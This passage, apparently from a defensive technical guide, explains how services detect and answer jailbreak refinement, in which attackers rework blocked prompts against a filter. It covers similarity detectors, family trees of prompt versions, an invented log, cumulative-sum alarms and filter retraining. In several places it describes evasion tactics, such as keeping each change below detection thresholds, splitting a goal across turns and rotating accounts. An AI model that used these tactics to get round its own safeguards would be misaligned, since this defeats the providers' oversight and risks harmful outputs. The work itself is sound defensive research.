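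In the unlinkable-identities result, each retry gives the attacker another chance and gives the defender no new information about who is behind it, whereas in refinement each retry can add a near-copy to the store and make the family easier to see. The defender's advantage in refinement shrinks if the attacker rewrites the whole text each time and sends it from a new account, or if many harmless users send similar requests, as novelists and security researchers might when their subject is close to a forbidden one.

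Khilar's barrier also applies to refinement, but with near-copies instead of shared topics. A family has to stand out from groups of ordinary users who send almost the same thing, such as people trying a popular template. Khilar's scores may not work well for refinement, though, because they rise when a group concentrates on one topic but fall when its queries are nearly identical, as versions of one sample tend to be. The effect may be modest, since exact repeats reduced one version's detection rate only from 79% to 73%.

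The failure at small shares is probably less serious for refinement. Khilar's monitor has to detect a pattern across a whole week's accounts, while a search for near-copies can find two related submissions among millions if chance matches are rare enough. Starting from known accounts also looks promising, because refinement often leaves a refused prompt that a reviewer can confirm as an attack and defenders can then use to search for related prompts. However, Khilar tested this approach only for model copying, and some of the related prompts may come from people who merely copied one they had found.

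Slow contamination remains a risk in both settings, since a family that grows over several months can raise the similarity threshold before the most dangerous versions arrive. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen reference alongside the one that updates weekly and checking how far their thresholds drift apart. A defender following refinement can build the frozen reference from a reviewed sample of old submissions.

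## Recognising refinement and judging how far it has got

A defender who has found a group of similar submissions still doesn't know whether anyone is refining an attack. Security cameras, letter templates and shared homework all produce harmless near-copies, and so does a developer who runs the same test prompts after every change to their program.

In refinement, each version depends on the verdicts on earlier ones. Someone refining an attack keeps the changes that seem to help and drops the others, so a different verdict would have led to a different next version. By contrast, a security camera would send the same pictures even if the service blocked every one, and a developer's fixed set of fifty prompts doesn't change with the previous day's results. Defenders can't observe this dependence directly, because they can't see what would have been submitted after a different verdict. They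 can look for signs of it, such as changes that follow blocks and stop after a pass, returns to an earlier version after a change that didn't help, and scores that drift towards the threshold.

These traces are evidence of refinement but not of bad intent. A nurse whose question about drug doses gets a refusal may well reword it three times, and those versions will depend on the verdicts just as an attacker's do. To tell the nurse from an attacker, someone has to look at what the versions ask for.

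### Testing whether the scores are related

The two-phase method that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 first collects similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores for them are related over time. The first phase works much like Blacklight, but its bands of pixel values are 80 wide instead of 50, so it tolerates larger changes. It also adds more secret randomness, for instance by occasionally moving a value up one band, so outsiders can't easily work out which changes would prevent a match. Lee and colleagues had found that altering a small number of well-spread pixels made Blacklight miss nearly identical pictures.

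Each matching query joins a group, and a group moves to the second phase once it has 15 queries. If the model labelled the group's first picture "dog", the detector lists its score for "dog" on every picture in the group, in order of arrival. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether the scores in a series are related to those shortly before them. For neighbouring scores only, the calculation is

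r = Σ (pₜ − p̄)(pₜ₋₁ − p̄) / Σ (pₜ − p̄)²

Q = n(n + 2) · r² / (n − 1)

where pₜ is the score of query t, p̄ is the average and n is the number of scores. The full test adds similar terms for scores further apart. A large Q is unlikely if the scores are unrelated.

Six scores that fall evenly from 0.9 to 0.4 give r = 0.5 and Q = 2.4. In the order 0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, the same scores give r = −0.19 and Q = 0.3, which is unremarkable. Unrelated scores would produce a Q of at least 2.4 about 12% of the time, so even a perfectly steady fall isn't convincing after six queries. Over 15 queries, a steady fall gives r = 0.8 and Q = 11.7, and unrelated scores would produce a Q at least that large less than once in a thousand series.

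Lee and colleagues chose series of 15 queries after trying shorter ones. They flag a group if a relation as strong as the one observed would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. At that cut-off, the test caught every 15-query attack series in their tuning data and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless series. A stricter cut-off of 1% would have caught only about half the attacks.

For the main evaluation, the researchers hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 camera stills. They tested five attacks: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, a variant of HopSkipJump designed to evade Blacklight, the Square Attack and SimBA. They ran each attack from 20 different starting pictures.

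| Detector | Detection rate, small pictures | False positive rate, small pictures | Detection rate, larger pictures | False positive rate, larger pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase method | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Blacklight, usual settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Lee and colleagues summarise this as a true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for earlier work. Blacklight's 0.97 comes from the small pictures and its 0.42 from the larger ones, so no single test produced both. All of these figures are averages over the five attacks. For the Boundary Attack alone, on the larger pictures, the new method had a true positive rate of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.09.

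The false positive rate also needs careful reading, because Lee and colleagues use the term in two ways. For this test, it means the share of flagged queries that were harmless, but elsewhere in the paper it means the share of harmless queries that were flagged. No large service could use a method that flagged 6% of all harmless requests. Reviewers could easily cope if 6% of the flags were wrong, but that share depends on how common attacks are. A detector that flags 940 attack queries and 60 harmless ones would flag 6,000 harmless ones if there were a hundred times as much similar harmless traffic.

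Another test gives better support for the basic idea. For each picture collection, Lee and colleagues prepared 100 attack series and 300 harmless ones, which consisted of unrelated pictures, one picture with varying random noise, or successive camera stills. The method flagged every attack and none of the harmless series, whereas Blacklight, at its usual settings, flagged nearly all the series of stills. The stills kept their natural order in this test. Lee and colleagues had shuffled them in the main evaluation, which would have removed any relation between neighbouring frames.

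However, the test only shows that scores are related over time, and verdicts are one possible reason. Scores would also change steadily if a camera filmed a sunset or somebody gradually darkened a photograph. The attacks tested were all programs that take many small steps, and the method needed about 20 queries to identify them on small pictures and 45 on larger ones. A person rewording a prompt may succeed or give up before the fifteenth version. Lee and colleagues did not test the method on text, where a single word can make the score jump.

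### Rebuilding a family

To see how a family developed, the defender has to work out which version came from which. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this automatically for pictures by linking each new query to the most similar earlier one. If the best match falls below a minimum similarity, the query stays unlinked. Attack programs try many small changes around the current version, then move to a new version and do the same again, so their links form a series of bursts joined by single steps, which Li, Zhang and colleagues call "spread and advance". Links between harmless queries form small, irregular clumps.

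The detector adds up the similarities of all the links in a family. An average would be easier to manipulate, because an attacker can lower it by making each version less similar to the last. Thirty links of 0.4 have a lower average than a single link of 0.95 between two harmless photographs, but they add up to 12. The detector picks out families with unusually large totals, and a small neural network then filters out harmless families based on their shape.

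The detector took about 20 queries on average to flag an attack, compared with 5 for Blacklight and PIHA, and it wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries. The delay made it harder to evade. Attackers who adjusted their changes to stay just below the similarity threshold succeeded about 4% of the time, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA.

An analyst can apply the same rule by hand by sorting the versions by time and treating the most similar earlier version as each one's likely parent. The times are essential because similarity has no direction, as Marmerola, Oikawa and colleagues (2016) explain in *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees*. If one text has a sentence that another lacks, someone may have added it to the first or deleted it from the second. Pictures sometimes contain a clue to the direction, since a cropped photograph is more likely to be the copy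 than the source.

A service can record when each version arrived, but not when someone made it. An attacker may write six drafts and submit the third one last. Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, therefore ignore collection times and work only from the programs' code. *Probabilistic Programming for Malware Analysis* (2016) treats the creation times and the family tree as uncertain and estimates them together, because knowing more about one helps to estimate the other.

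Once the versions are linked, the simplest shape is a chain, in which somebody changes the latest version each time. A branch appears when two versions have the same parent, often because somebody gave up on a change and went back to an earlier version. Wikipedia histories branch in a similar way when an editor undoes a revision. In Marmerola and colleagues' collection of articles, 74% of histories with ten versions had no branches, compared with 55% of those with twenty. When a version and its likely parent came from different accounts, the attack has probably passed from one person to another, although one person may control both accounts.

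A version can also have two parents. *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (2018) describes pictures made by pasting part of one photograph into another, and someone could similarly combine the opening of one jailbreak with the request from another. Linking each version to only one parent would hide the other. To find a second parent, Ul Haq and colleagues list the functions that a program has but its parent lacks, then search for them in versions outside its line of descent. If one of those versions shares more than three of the functions, they add a link to it. A defender could do the same with the sentences of a prompt.

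The defender should merge automatically generated copies before counting refinement steps. Ul Haq and colleagues treat repackaged programs with the same set of functions as one version, which reduced 1,354 files from one family to six versions.

### How far to trust the tree

Researchers can check these methods on programs whose real history is known. An early paper, *Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference* (Jang, Woo and Brumley, 2013), reported mean accuracy of over 84% on ordinary software and over 72% on malware. Ul Haq and colleagues tested their method on 631 releases of 13 open-source programs. It averaged 95% for placing versions in the right order of descent, but only 64% on the text editor Notepad++.

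The method's most common error arose when a version resembled the version two steps later more than the next one. This error occurred in all but one of the programs, and it either swapped two versions or created a false branch. For example, the method placed PuTTYgen 0.60 before 0.59. Sorting by time prevents such swaps if people submit versions in the order they made them, but it doesn't prevent false branches. An apparent return to an earlier version may simply mean somebody undid part of their last change.

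Missing versions cause further errors. If version 3 is missing from a chain, version 4 will probably link to version 2, and two modest changes will look like one large one. If versions 4 and 5 were both made from the missing version, version 5 may appear to descend from version 4, as if one person had copied the other when both had copied version 3. When the original is missing, some other version takes its place at the root. Marmerola and colleagues' method always puts one of the documents it has at the root, and a defender who assumes this document is the original may blame the wrong person for inventing the attack.

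*Face Phylogeny Tree Using Basis Functions* (2020), which reconstructs how people edited photographs of faces, handles this uncertainty by listing the three most likely roots instead of one. Its diagrams also use different arrows for direct parents and more distant ancestors. An analyst can use the second kind of arrow when a version seems to be missing between two submissions.

### A worked example: twelve submissions from four accounts

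The log below is invented. It shows prompts sent to a chatbot whose filter blocks everything that scores above 0.50. The defender links two prompts only if their similarity is at least 0.60.

| No. | Time | Account | Score | Margin | Most similar earlier prompt | Next most similar | Likely parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | A | 0.94 | 0.44 | None | None | None |
| 2 | 09:06 | A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 (0.91) | None | 1 |
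| 3 | 09:11 | A | 0.93 | 0.43 | 2 (0.89) | 1 (0.84) | 2 |
| 4 | 09:19 | A | 0.83 | 0.33 | 2 (0.87) | 3 (0.80) | 2 |
| 5 | 09:30 | D | 0.21 | Passed | 1 (0.18) | 2 (0.17) | None |
| 6 | 09:33 | D | 0.22 | Passed | 5 (0.97) | 1 (0.18) | 5 |
| 7 | 10:02 | B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 4 (0.90) | 2 (0.81) | 4 |
| 8 | 10:10 | B | 0.71 | 0.21 | 7 (0.92) | 4 (0.85) | 7 |
| 9 | 10:21 | B | 0.74 | 0.24 | 7 (0.88) | 8 (0.87) | 7 or 8 |
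| 10 | 10:30 | B | 0.66 | 0.16 | 8 (0.90) | 9 (0.86) | 8 |
| 11 | 13:45 | C | 0.58 | 0.08 | 10 (0.71) | 8 (0.69) | 10, perhaps indirectly |
| 12 | 13:52 | C | 0.56 | 0.06 | 11 (0.93) | 10 (0.70) | 11 |

Account D's two prompts are more alike than any other pair, but they don't resemble anyone else's. The filter allowed both, and their scores hardly differ. D may have filled in the same template twice, and nothing here calls for a closer look.

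The other ten prompts form one family. Its main line runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, with prompts 3 and 9 as dead ends. Account B's first prompt closely resembles A's last one, so whoever runs B had probably seen A's prompt. The link from 10 to 11 has a similarity of only 0.71, while the family's other links are between 0.87 and 0.93, and the two prompts are more than three hours apart. Some versions between them are probably missing, perhaps because somebody tested them elsewhere.

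If the defender had lost B's four prompts, and the similarity between prompts 4 and 11 were 0.62, C would appear to have taken over directly from A and cut the margin from 0.33 to 0.08 in one step.

To judge the trend, the defender should use all ten versions, because the main line leaves out the failures. In 43 of the 45 possible pairs, the later version has the smaller margin. If the margins were in random order, a fall at least this consistent would occur only about once in 67,000 orderings, so the family is clearly getting closer to the threshold.

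It is harder to say when it will get there. Excluding the uncertain link, each step along the main line reduced the margin by 0.02 to 0.07, with an average of 0.05. Prompt 12 has a margin of 0.06, so one to three more successful changes would be enough. Two of the family's nine changes so far raised the score, so it is reasonable to allow for one unsuccessful change. The next version to pass could then come within four submissions. At the family's usual pace while active, this could take less than an hour, but C may stop for the day. The estimate is based on only six steps and assumes that later changes will help as much as earlier ones, although the latest step was the smallest.

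The two dead ends may also be a sign that the service is leaking the score. The filter blocked all ten prompts, so the senders should have had no way of knowing that prompts 3 and 9 had raised it. Yet nobody seems to have continued from 3, and 10 looks more like 8 than like 9. Two cases could easily be coincidence, but the defender should check whether the wording or speed of refusals varies with the score.

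### What the margin measures

The margin shrinks as an attack progresses, even before anything gets through, but it shrinks unevenly. Many classifiers give scores very close to 1 for anything obviously forbidden, so an attacker can make a lot of progress before the margin visibly changes. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p, spread these scores out. They are 6.9 for a score of 0.999, 2.2 for 0.90 and 0 for 0.50. If the threshold is 0.50, moving from 0.999 to 0.90 covers about two thirds of the distance to it in log-odds, but only a fifth of the margin. A defender can plot both measures and treat the forecast as doubtful if the two give different results.

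In some attacks on image classifiers, the margin is a poor measure of progress. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already has the wanted label and makes it look more like the original, the picture the attacker is trying to disguise. It stays near the border almost from the start, so its margins stay small. To follow its progress, a defender has to measure how far each version is from the original.

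An earlier detector flagged accounts that sent many pictures close to the border, meaning pictures for which the model's two highest label scores were nearly equal. Lee and colleagues object that this warning may come too late, because an attacker near the border is close to success and can finish from another account. The direction of movement can give an earlier warning than closeness alone.

### When the submissions stop

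If the family in the example ends at prompt 12, C may have given up, found a version that works, or moved to another account or service. The last recorded verdict helps to decide between these. If the last version passed, success is the obvious explanation, and the defender can look for the same text reappearing with small changes in the request as people use the working prompt. If the last version was far from the threshold after many failures, the attacker is more likely to have given up. Prompt 12 was blocked by a margin of only 0.06, so C has less reason to give up, if C knows how close it was.

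The finished version may also be in the records but not linked to the family. The defender can search again with a lower similarity threshold, particularly among prompts that passed shortly after the family seemed to stop. A family can also seem to stop because the defender's system cleared its records. Li, Zhang and colleagues' detector and Blacklight both do this regularly, and an attack that continues afterwards looks like one family that stopped and another that began.

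An end to submissions is by itself weak evidence that the danger has passed. The malware author who uploaded three versions in about fifteen minutes stopped because the program was ready, so a defender who closed the case at that point would have missed the release.

### Adding up small advances

No single step in the example is dramatic, so a defender who waits for a sudden drop in the margin may never raise an alarm. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small changes instead:

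Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest measurement, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and S starts at 0. The defender raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. S can't fall below zero, so a long harmless period doesn't build up a negative total that would hide a later attack.

For the invented family, let xₜ be how much the margin shrank since the previous version, with k = 0.03 and h = 0.10.

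| Prompt | Margin | xₜ | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The alarm comes at prompt 8, while the margin is still 0.21 and four of the family's recorded versions are yet to arrive. The sum carries over from account A to account B because the defender has already linked the two. If each account had a separate sum, it would have restarted from zero with B's first prompt.

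k has to be larger than the average xₜ in harmless families and smaller than the average in attacks. If k is 0.03 and an attacker reduces the margin by 0.02 with each version, every term is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so S stays at zero. The attacker gets from a margin of 0.44 to the threshold in 22 versions without causing an alarm. The defender should therefore compare known attack families with harmless ones before relying on the sum.

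### An audit of the method inside conversations

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested a cumulative-sum monitor on conversations in which an attacker divided a forbidden goal over four turns. The monitor gave each turn a harmfulness score. Its xₜ was the logarithm of how much more likely that score was in an attack than in an ordinary conversation. Evidence of an attack therefore counted as positive and evidence against it as negative, so no separate k was needed. In theory, such a rule detects a change about as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, but only if xₜ is on average negative in harmless conversations and positive once an attack begins.

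The researchers ran 1,000 conversations on each of six openly available language models. Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor never raised an alarm in 2,220 of those (87.89%). It raised one in 523 of the other 3,474 conversations (15.1%), so it was slightly less likely to raise an alarm when a jailbreak succeeded than when none did.

According to Pratap and colleagues, the assumption failed because each turn was polite and looked harmless. The goal was visible only when the turns were taken together, so the scores stayed in the ordinary range and the sum did not build up. By the time the conversation as a whole looked harmful, the model had already given the answer.

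The audit has some limits. The earlier work on monitoring conversations did not say how to combine the scores, so Pratap and colleagues chose the cumulative sum themselves. That work reported a 93% success rate on test conversations whose individual steps looked more suspicious than those in the audit. Pratap and colleagues used a keyword list to score half of the audited conversations and a language model to score the other half, and the published totals combine the two. The keyword list may have caused many of the misses. Four turns also give a cumulative sum very little time to build up.

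The test appears to have consisted entirely of attack attempts, so the 15.1% is not a reliable estimate of how often the monitor would disturb ordinary users. The conversations without a jailbreak were probably failed attacks, and a defender may want alarms on those too.

The audited attacks split up a task, whereas a person refining a prompt sends changed copies of the same request. The failure therefore shows how a cumulative sum of margins across a family could miss refinement, not that it would. If the attacker finds a wording that the filter doesn't recognise, the first version may already score in the harmless range, leaving no falling margin to add up.

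### Getting past the filter and doing harm

The audit's alarms were also a poor guide to which models gave harmful answers. The monitor flagged 26.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma 4, which was jailbroken in 21.0% of them, but only 12.7% of those with DeepSeek-R1, which was jailbroken in 75.7%. A monitor given only the attacker's messages has no information about how the model responds.

Refinement raises the same problem, because changes that lower a filter's score can also weaken the attack, as they often did in *LLMail-Inject*. A shrinking margin may therefore mean that an attack is becoming either more dangerous or less effective.

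The defender can find out by measuring the effect separately, running each version on an isolated copy of the chatbot with the filter switched off. A reviewer can then rate from 0 to 10 how useful each answer would be for the forbidden purpose. The ratings below are invented and continue the example.

| Prompt | Filter margin | Usefulness if the attack is holding together | Usefulness if it is falling apart |
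|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 7 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 7 | 1 |

The filter's records are identical in both cases. If the ratings stay near 7, the next version may get a dangerous answer, so the case is urgent. If they drop to 1, the next version may pass the filter but get nothing of value, and the sender will probably go on to restore what the changes removed. From then on, the filter's margin is of little use for judging progress, and the defender needs to follow the usefulness of the answers.

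These ratings also have limits. Pratap and colleagues used an automated judge, whose ratings people checked on a sample, to decide whether a model had meaningfully complied with the request. A model can comply and still give instructions that don't work, which may take a subject expert to judge. An answer can also be accurate but no more helpful than a library book. For a malware scanner, the equivalent check is whether the altered program still runs and does its damage, which running it in a sandbox can often show.

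## Choosing a response

In the invented family of twelve prompts, the cumulative sum raised an alarm at prompt 8, while the filter was still blocking every version. The defender now has to choose a response, and anything the attacker notices about it becomes feedback. If the service closes account B a minute after prompt 8, whoever runs the account can guess that prompt 8 was the cause. If it closes A and B together, the attacker can also infer that the defender has linked them and probably hasn't noticed any account still open. Waiting is also risky because a version that gets past the filter can do harm and gives the attacker the most useful feedback.

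The defender reveals least by responding in a way the attacker already expects. Suppose the defender lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30, but only for prompts that match the family. A new version that scores 0.47 would have passed before. Now its sender gets the same refusal as for every earlier version, and may well abandon a change that would have worked. The refusal needs its usual wording and delay, or the attacker may notice the difference. The lower threshold also affects other users who send similar prompts, so the defender should first check how much ordinary traffic matches the family.

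| Response | What it denies the attacker | What it costs ordinary users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate block or ban | The answer, or further use of the account | A mistake interrupts their work at once | Shows which version caused it |
| Delayed or randomly timed ban | Knowledge of which version caused it | They can't tell what they did wrong | The account keeps working in the meantime |
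| Coarser answers | Scores and reasons that guide the next change | Less help with rewording a harmless request | The attacker still sees blocks and passes |
| Rate limit | Speed | Delays for people with a lot of honest work | More accounts restore the speed |
| Costlier accounts | Cheap replacements for closed accounts | People without the right card or documents can't join | Well-funded attackers can pay |
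| Continued observation | Knowledge that anyone has noticed | The provider keeps more of their data for longer | The next version may pass |

### Giving the attacker less to work with

A delayed ban works best if the service keeps refusing prompts from the attack family in the meantime. If an account sends 20 prompts a day and the ban comes after a random delay of one to seven days, the attacker has to consider 20 to 140 later prompts as possible causes. If the delay were always two days, they could count back to the prompt that triggered the ban.

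Attackers who get only labels, without scores, usually need more queries to refine an attack, which gives the defender more versions to notice. However, some customers use the scores for legitimate work, and a nurse whose question is refused without explanation won't know how to rephrase it.

A provider can also make the answers less reliable. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, list randomised feedback among the defences available when a model is answering queries. If each block-or-pass verdict is wrong with probability q, it carries at most

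1 + q·log₂q + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

bits of information, instead of one bit. At q = 0.1 this is 0.53 bits, so a search that needed ten reliable verdicts needs about 19 unreliable ones. At q = 0.25 it needs about 53. Applied to all traffic, though, an error rate of 10% would refuse one harmless request in ten and allow one forbidden request in ten. A provider could reasonably use random errors only within a suspected family, and only to refuse versions that would otherwise pass.

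Rate limits affect fewer people if they count refusals instead of requests, since most users rarely get refused. With ten refusals allowed per day, an attack that needs 70 refused queries takes a week and one that needs 1,000 takes over three months. Using ten accounts would cut the longer attack to ten days. To prevent this, the provider can give all near-copies in a family one shared allowance, so that a new account doesn't bring new attempts. Making accounts more expensive also discourages retries, which otherwise cost very little when the provider can't link identities.

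### When to stop watching

Watching lets the defender collect more versions and perhaps find more accounts. In the invented family, if each of the next four submissions has a one-in-four chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. That risk may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a rude poem, but not if it is a usable recipe for a poison.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Rapid Response* that a defence that learns from successful attacks may be inadequate on its own when a single harmful answer can directly cause substantial damage. Such a defence is more suitable when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the provider then has time to intervene. It is also more suitable if people tend to try a jailbreak on something mild, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous.

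For severe harms, the defender should stop relying on observation as soon as a family looks like a real attack, even if the margin is still large. The service can refuse every matching prompt and hold doubtful answers until someone has checked them. The defender can still study the versions on an isolated copy of the chatbot, where a successful attack does no damage.

### What a quick reaction costs ordinary users

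Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, measured the trade-off between stopping attackers and not disturbing everyone else. They ran a special version of Lakera's password game in October and November 2024, with randomly assigned models and tasks, and collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players. Since every player was an attacker, the researchers added 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and wrote 60 harmless but borderline ones, such as a question about how to protect a password.

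They score a defence by

V = (1 − λ)·Q + λ·R

where Q is the share of attackers who never succeed and R is the share of harmless sessions that the defence does not block. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much weight ordinary users should get.

The simplest defence tested that reacts to earlier attempts closes a session after T flags. The hardest cases were sessions a player had won with a final prompt that none of the defences flagged. With all the defences combined and T = 3, it would have stopped 75% of these, because the players' earlier attempts had set off enough flags. This figure comes from replaying old sessions, so the players couldn't respond by starting a new session or spacing out their attempts. The share would probably be lower against people who can.

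Pfister and colleagues had no harmless sessions with several prompts, so they assumed that false flags occur independently. If the defence wrongly flags a share p of prompts, a user who sends L prompts avoids being locked out with probability

Σ C(L, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to T − 1.

With GPT-4o-mini, the combined defences wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary prompts and 32.2% of borderline ones. For a session of 20 prompts, the formula gives these results:

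| Flags before the session closes | Users with ordinary prompts locked out | Users with borderline prompts locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 98% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 82% |
| 10 | Practically none | 8% |

Locking users out after three flagged prompts hardly affects most people, but it shuts out almost everyone whose work is close to the forbidden subject. A security teacher, for example, might send several borderline prompts every day, though few people would send 20 in a row.

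Locking out even 0.9% of innocent users can do more harm than good if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 100,000 ordinary sessions of this length and 100 attacks like those in the replay. A limit of three flags would stop about 75 attackers and lock out about 900 innocent users. The formula for V doesn't include how common attackers are, so a developer has to account for that when choosing λ. Pfister and colleagues found that two flags was the best limit for the borderline users at λ = 0.4, but a service with few attackers would need a much higher λ.

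In a comparison of ways to combine three defences, blocking a prompt when any of them flagged it stopped 87% of the attacks and let through 62% of the borderline harmless prompts. Blocking a prompt only when all three flagged it stopped 15% of the attacks and let through 99% of the harmless prompts. A defender who tracks families of related attacks could use the first rule for prompts that match a suspected family and a more lenient one for all others, so that fewer users have harmless prompts blocked.

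Counting refusals misses some of the harm a defense does to legitimate users. When Pfister and colleagues gave GPT-4 a long set of defensive instructions, its answers to harmless prompts were typically about 15% shorter than without them. Users who still get an answer may therefore get a worse one, and they have no refusal to report.

### Blocking the family

A filter that blocks only the exact versions it has seen will miss the next version. Because no existing defence withstood every attack, Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Their system starts with a successful jailbreak that someone has detected. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes variants for other forbidden requests. The developer then uses the variants and harmless prompts to update the filter.

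Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreak strategies against three chatbots, making 1,000 attempts to generate variants for each strategy. They compared five ways of using the results:

- writing text patterns to search for;
- retraining the language model that serves as the filter;
- training a simple classifier on embeddings;
- showing the filter the five most similar known attacks;
- adding protective text to each user's prompt.

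Retraining the filter worked best. After it was retrained on one example of each strategy, attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified forms that the filter had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Text patterns also did well against the original strategies but lost much more of their advantage against the modified ones, presumably because they depend on wording.

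Retraining the filter on the observed examples alone left attacks with an average success rate of 12%, while adding the generated variants reduced it to about 1.3%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts. However, the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat, which Peng and colleagues say may partly explain why the increase was so small.

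The experiment also didn't test how attackers would probe the updated filter and adapt to it, because the researchers prepared the modified attacks in advance. In practice, an attacker can easily notice when an update stops a whole family of attacks at once, and may then abandon that family and start another. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nevertheless adopted the approach for some of its safeguards.

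### From days to hours

Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter that detects prompts unlike those in its training data and uses them to update itself. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for Meta's LlamaGuard filter. On familiar prompts, it kept an F1 score of 85%. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests the filter would block. Relying on unfamiliarity can also miss harmful prompts that look ordinary and single out harmless ones that are unusual.

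*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 as its main way of updating its filter. The company's security team first confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then produce about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless, and the system checks them and retrains the filter.

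Many of the harmless samples are deliberately similar to harmful ones. For example, if the new threat is help with illegal gambling, they include requests for material that discourages gambling. Without such samples, the filter could learn to block the whole subject. The system also checks which way the current filter tends to err on the new threat and adjusts the training samples to correct that tendency.

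An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats with people only having to confirm them. These figures come from the company's staff and their academic partners, who published them when the deployment was still recent.

Even 16 hours is too long for the invented family, because the next version to pass the filter might arrive within an hour. The defender needs a quick measure, such as a lower threshold for close matches, until the retrained filter is ready. Sangfor's automatic search for new harmful subjects would also miss a family this small. It groups the conversations that lie farthest from their ten nearest training examples and alerts a person only when a group reaches 30.

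### How filters go out of date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied what happens when nobody updates the filter. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from the *Do Anything Now* collection.

Most of the other jailbreaks came from 76 prompts on the JailbreakChat website. The researchers had no record of how often people used each prompt, so they simulated usage from archived votes. They drew ten prompts at random for each day. On average, half the draws favoured prompts with many votes, to represent novices looking for something popular. The rest favoured prompts that were gaining votes quickly, to represent experienced users who follow new developments.

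A detector was trained on the first month and then left unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Another version was retrained every week on its own verdicts. It labelled the week's prompts, added them to its training data as if the labels were correct, and was retrained on that data before classifying the following week's prompts.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% of requests |
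|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as correct ones, at no labelling cost, but only when it had enough correctly labelled data to start with. With only one week of such data, the self-trained detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1% of requests. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 95.5% when retrained every two months, which is no better than a detector that was never retrained.

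Two features of the data probably made self-training look easier than it would be on a live service. Each JailbreakChat prompt appears about 40 times on average with different requests attached, so many of the later attacks were old ones with a new question. The data also has one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts. If a live service had one in 10,000, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would correctly flag about 100 prompts in a million and wrongly flag about 1,000. A filter retrained on those prompts would treat them all as jailbreaks, though ten out of eleven were harmless. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, which rules out the kind of refinement a defender most needs to catch.

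Self-training failed on unfamiliar attacks, where the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts from two automated attack methods that had produced harmful answers. A second system, called active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It looks for harmful answers, separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request and tries that part with ten other forbidden requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. This works even when the wording is completely new, but only after the chatbot has produced a harmful answer, so it is better suited to finding material for the next update than to preventing the first severe harm.

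### When attackers supply the examples

Training a filter on attacks lets attackers choose some of its training data. Huang and colleagues found that manipulating about 1% of the training data can be enough to make a filter block most harmless requests on a chosen subject or miss many harmful ones. This is a more direct danger than the slow campaigns that distort a monitor's calibration, because it can change the filter's verdicts.

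Defenders can reduce the risk by treating attack samples as untrusted, even after confirming that they are real attacks. They should inspect some of the generated variants before training on them, then test each new filter on a fixed collection of harmless and harmful prompts that no recent submission could have influenced. They should break down the results by subject, since a filter that starts blocking every question about contract law could still have a good overall average. Keeping the previous filter ready lets them restore it quickly if the new one works poorly.

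### Reviewers, appeals and authorised testers

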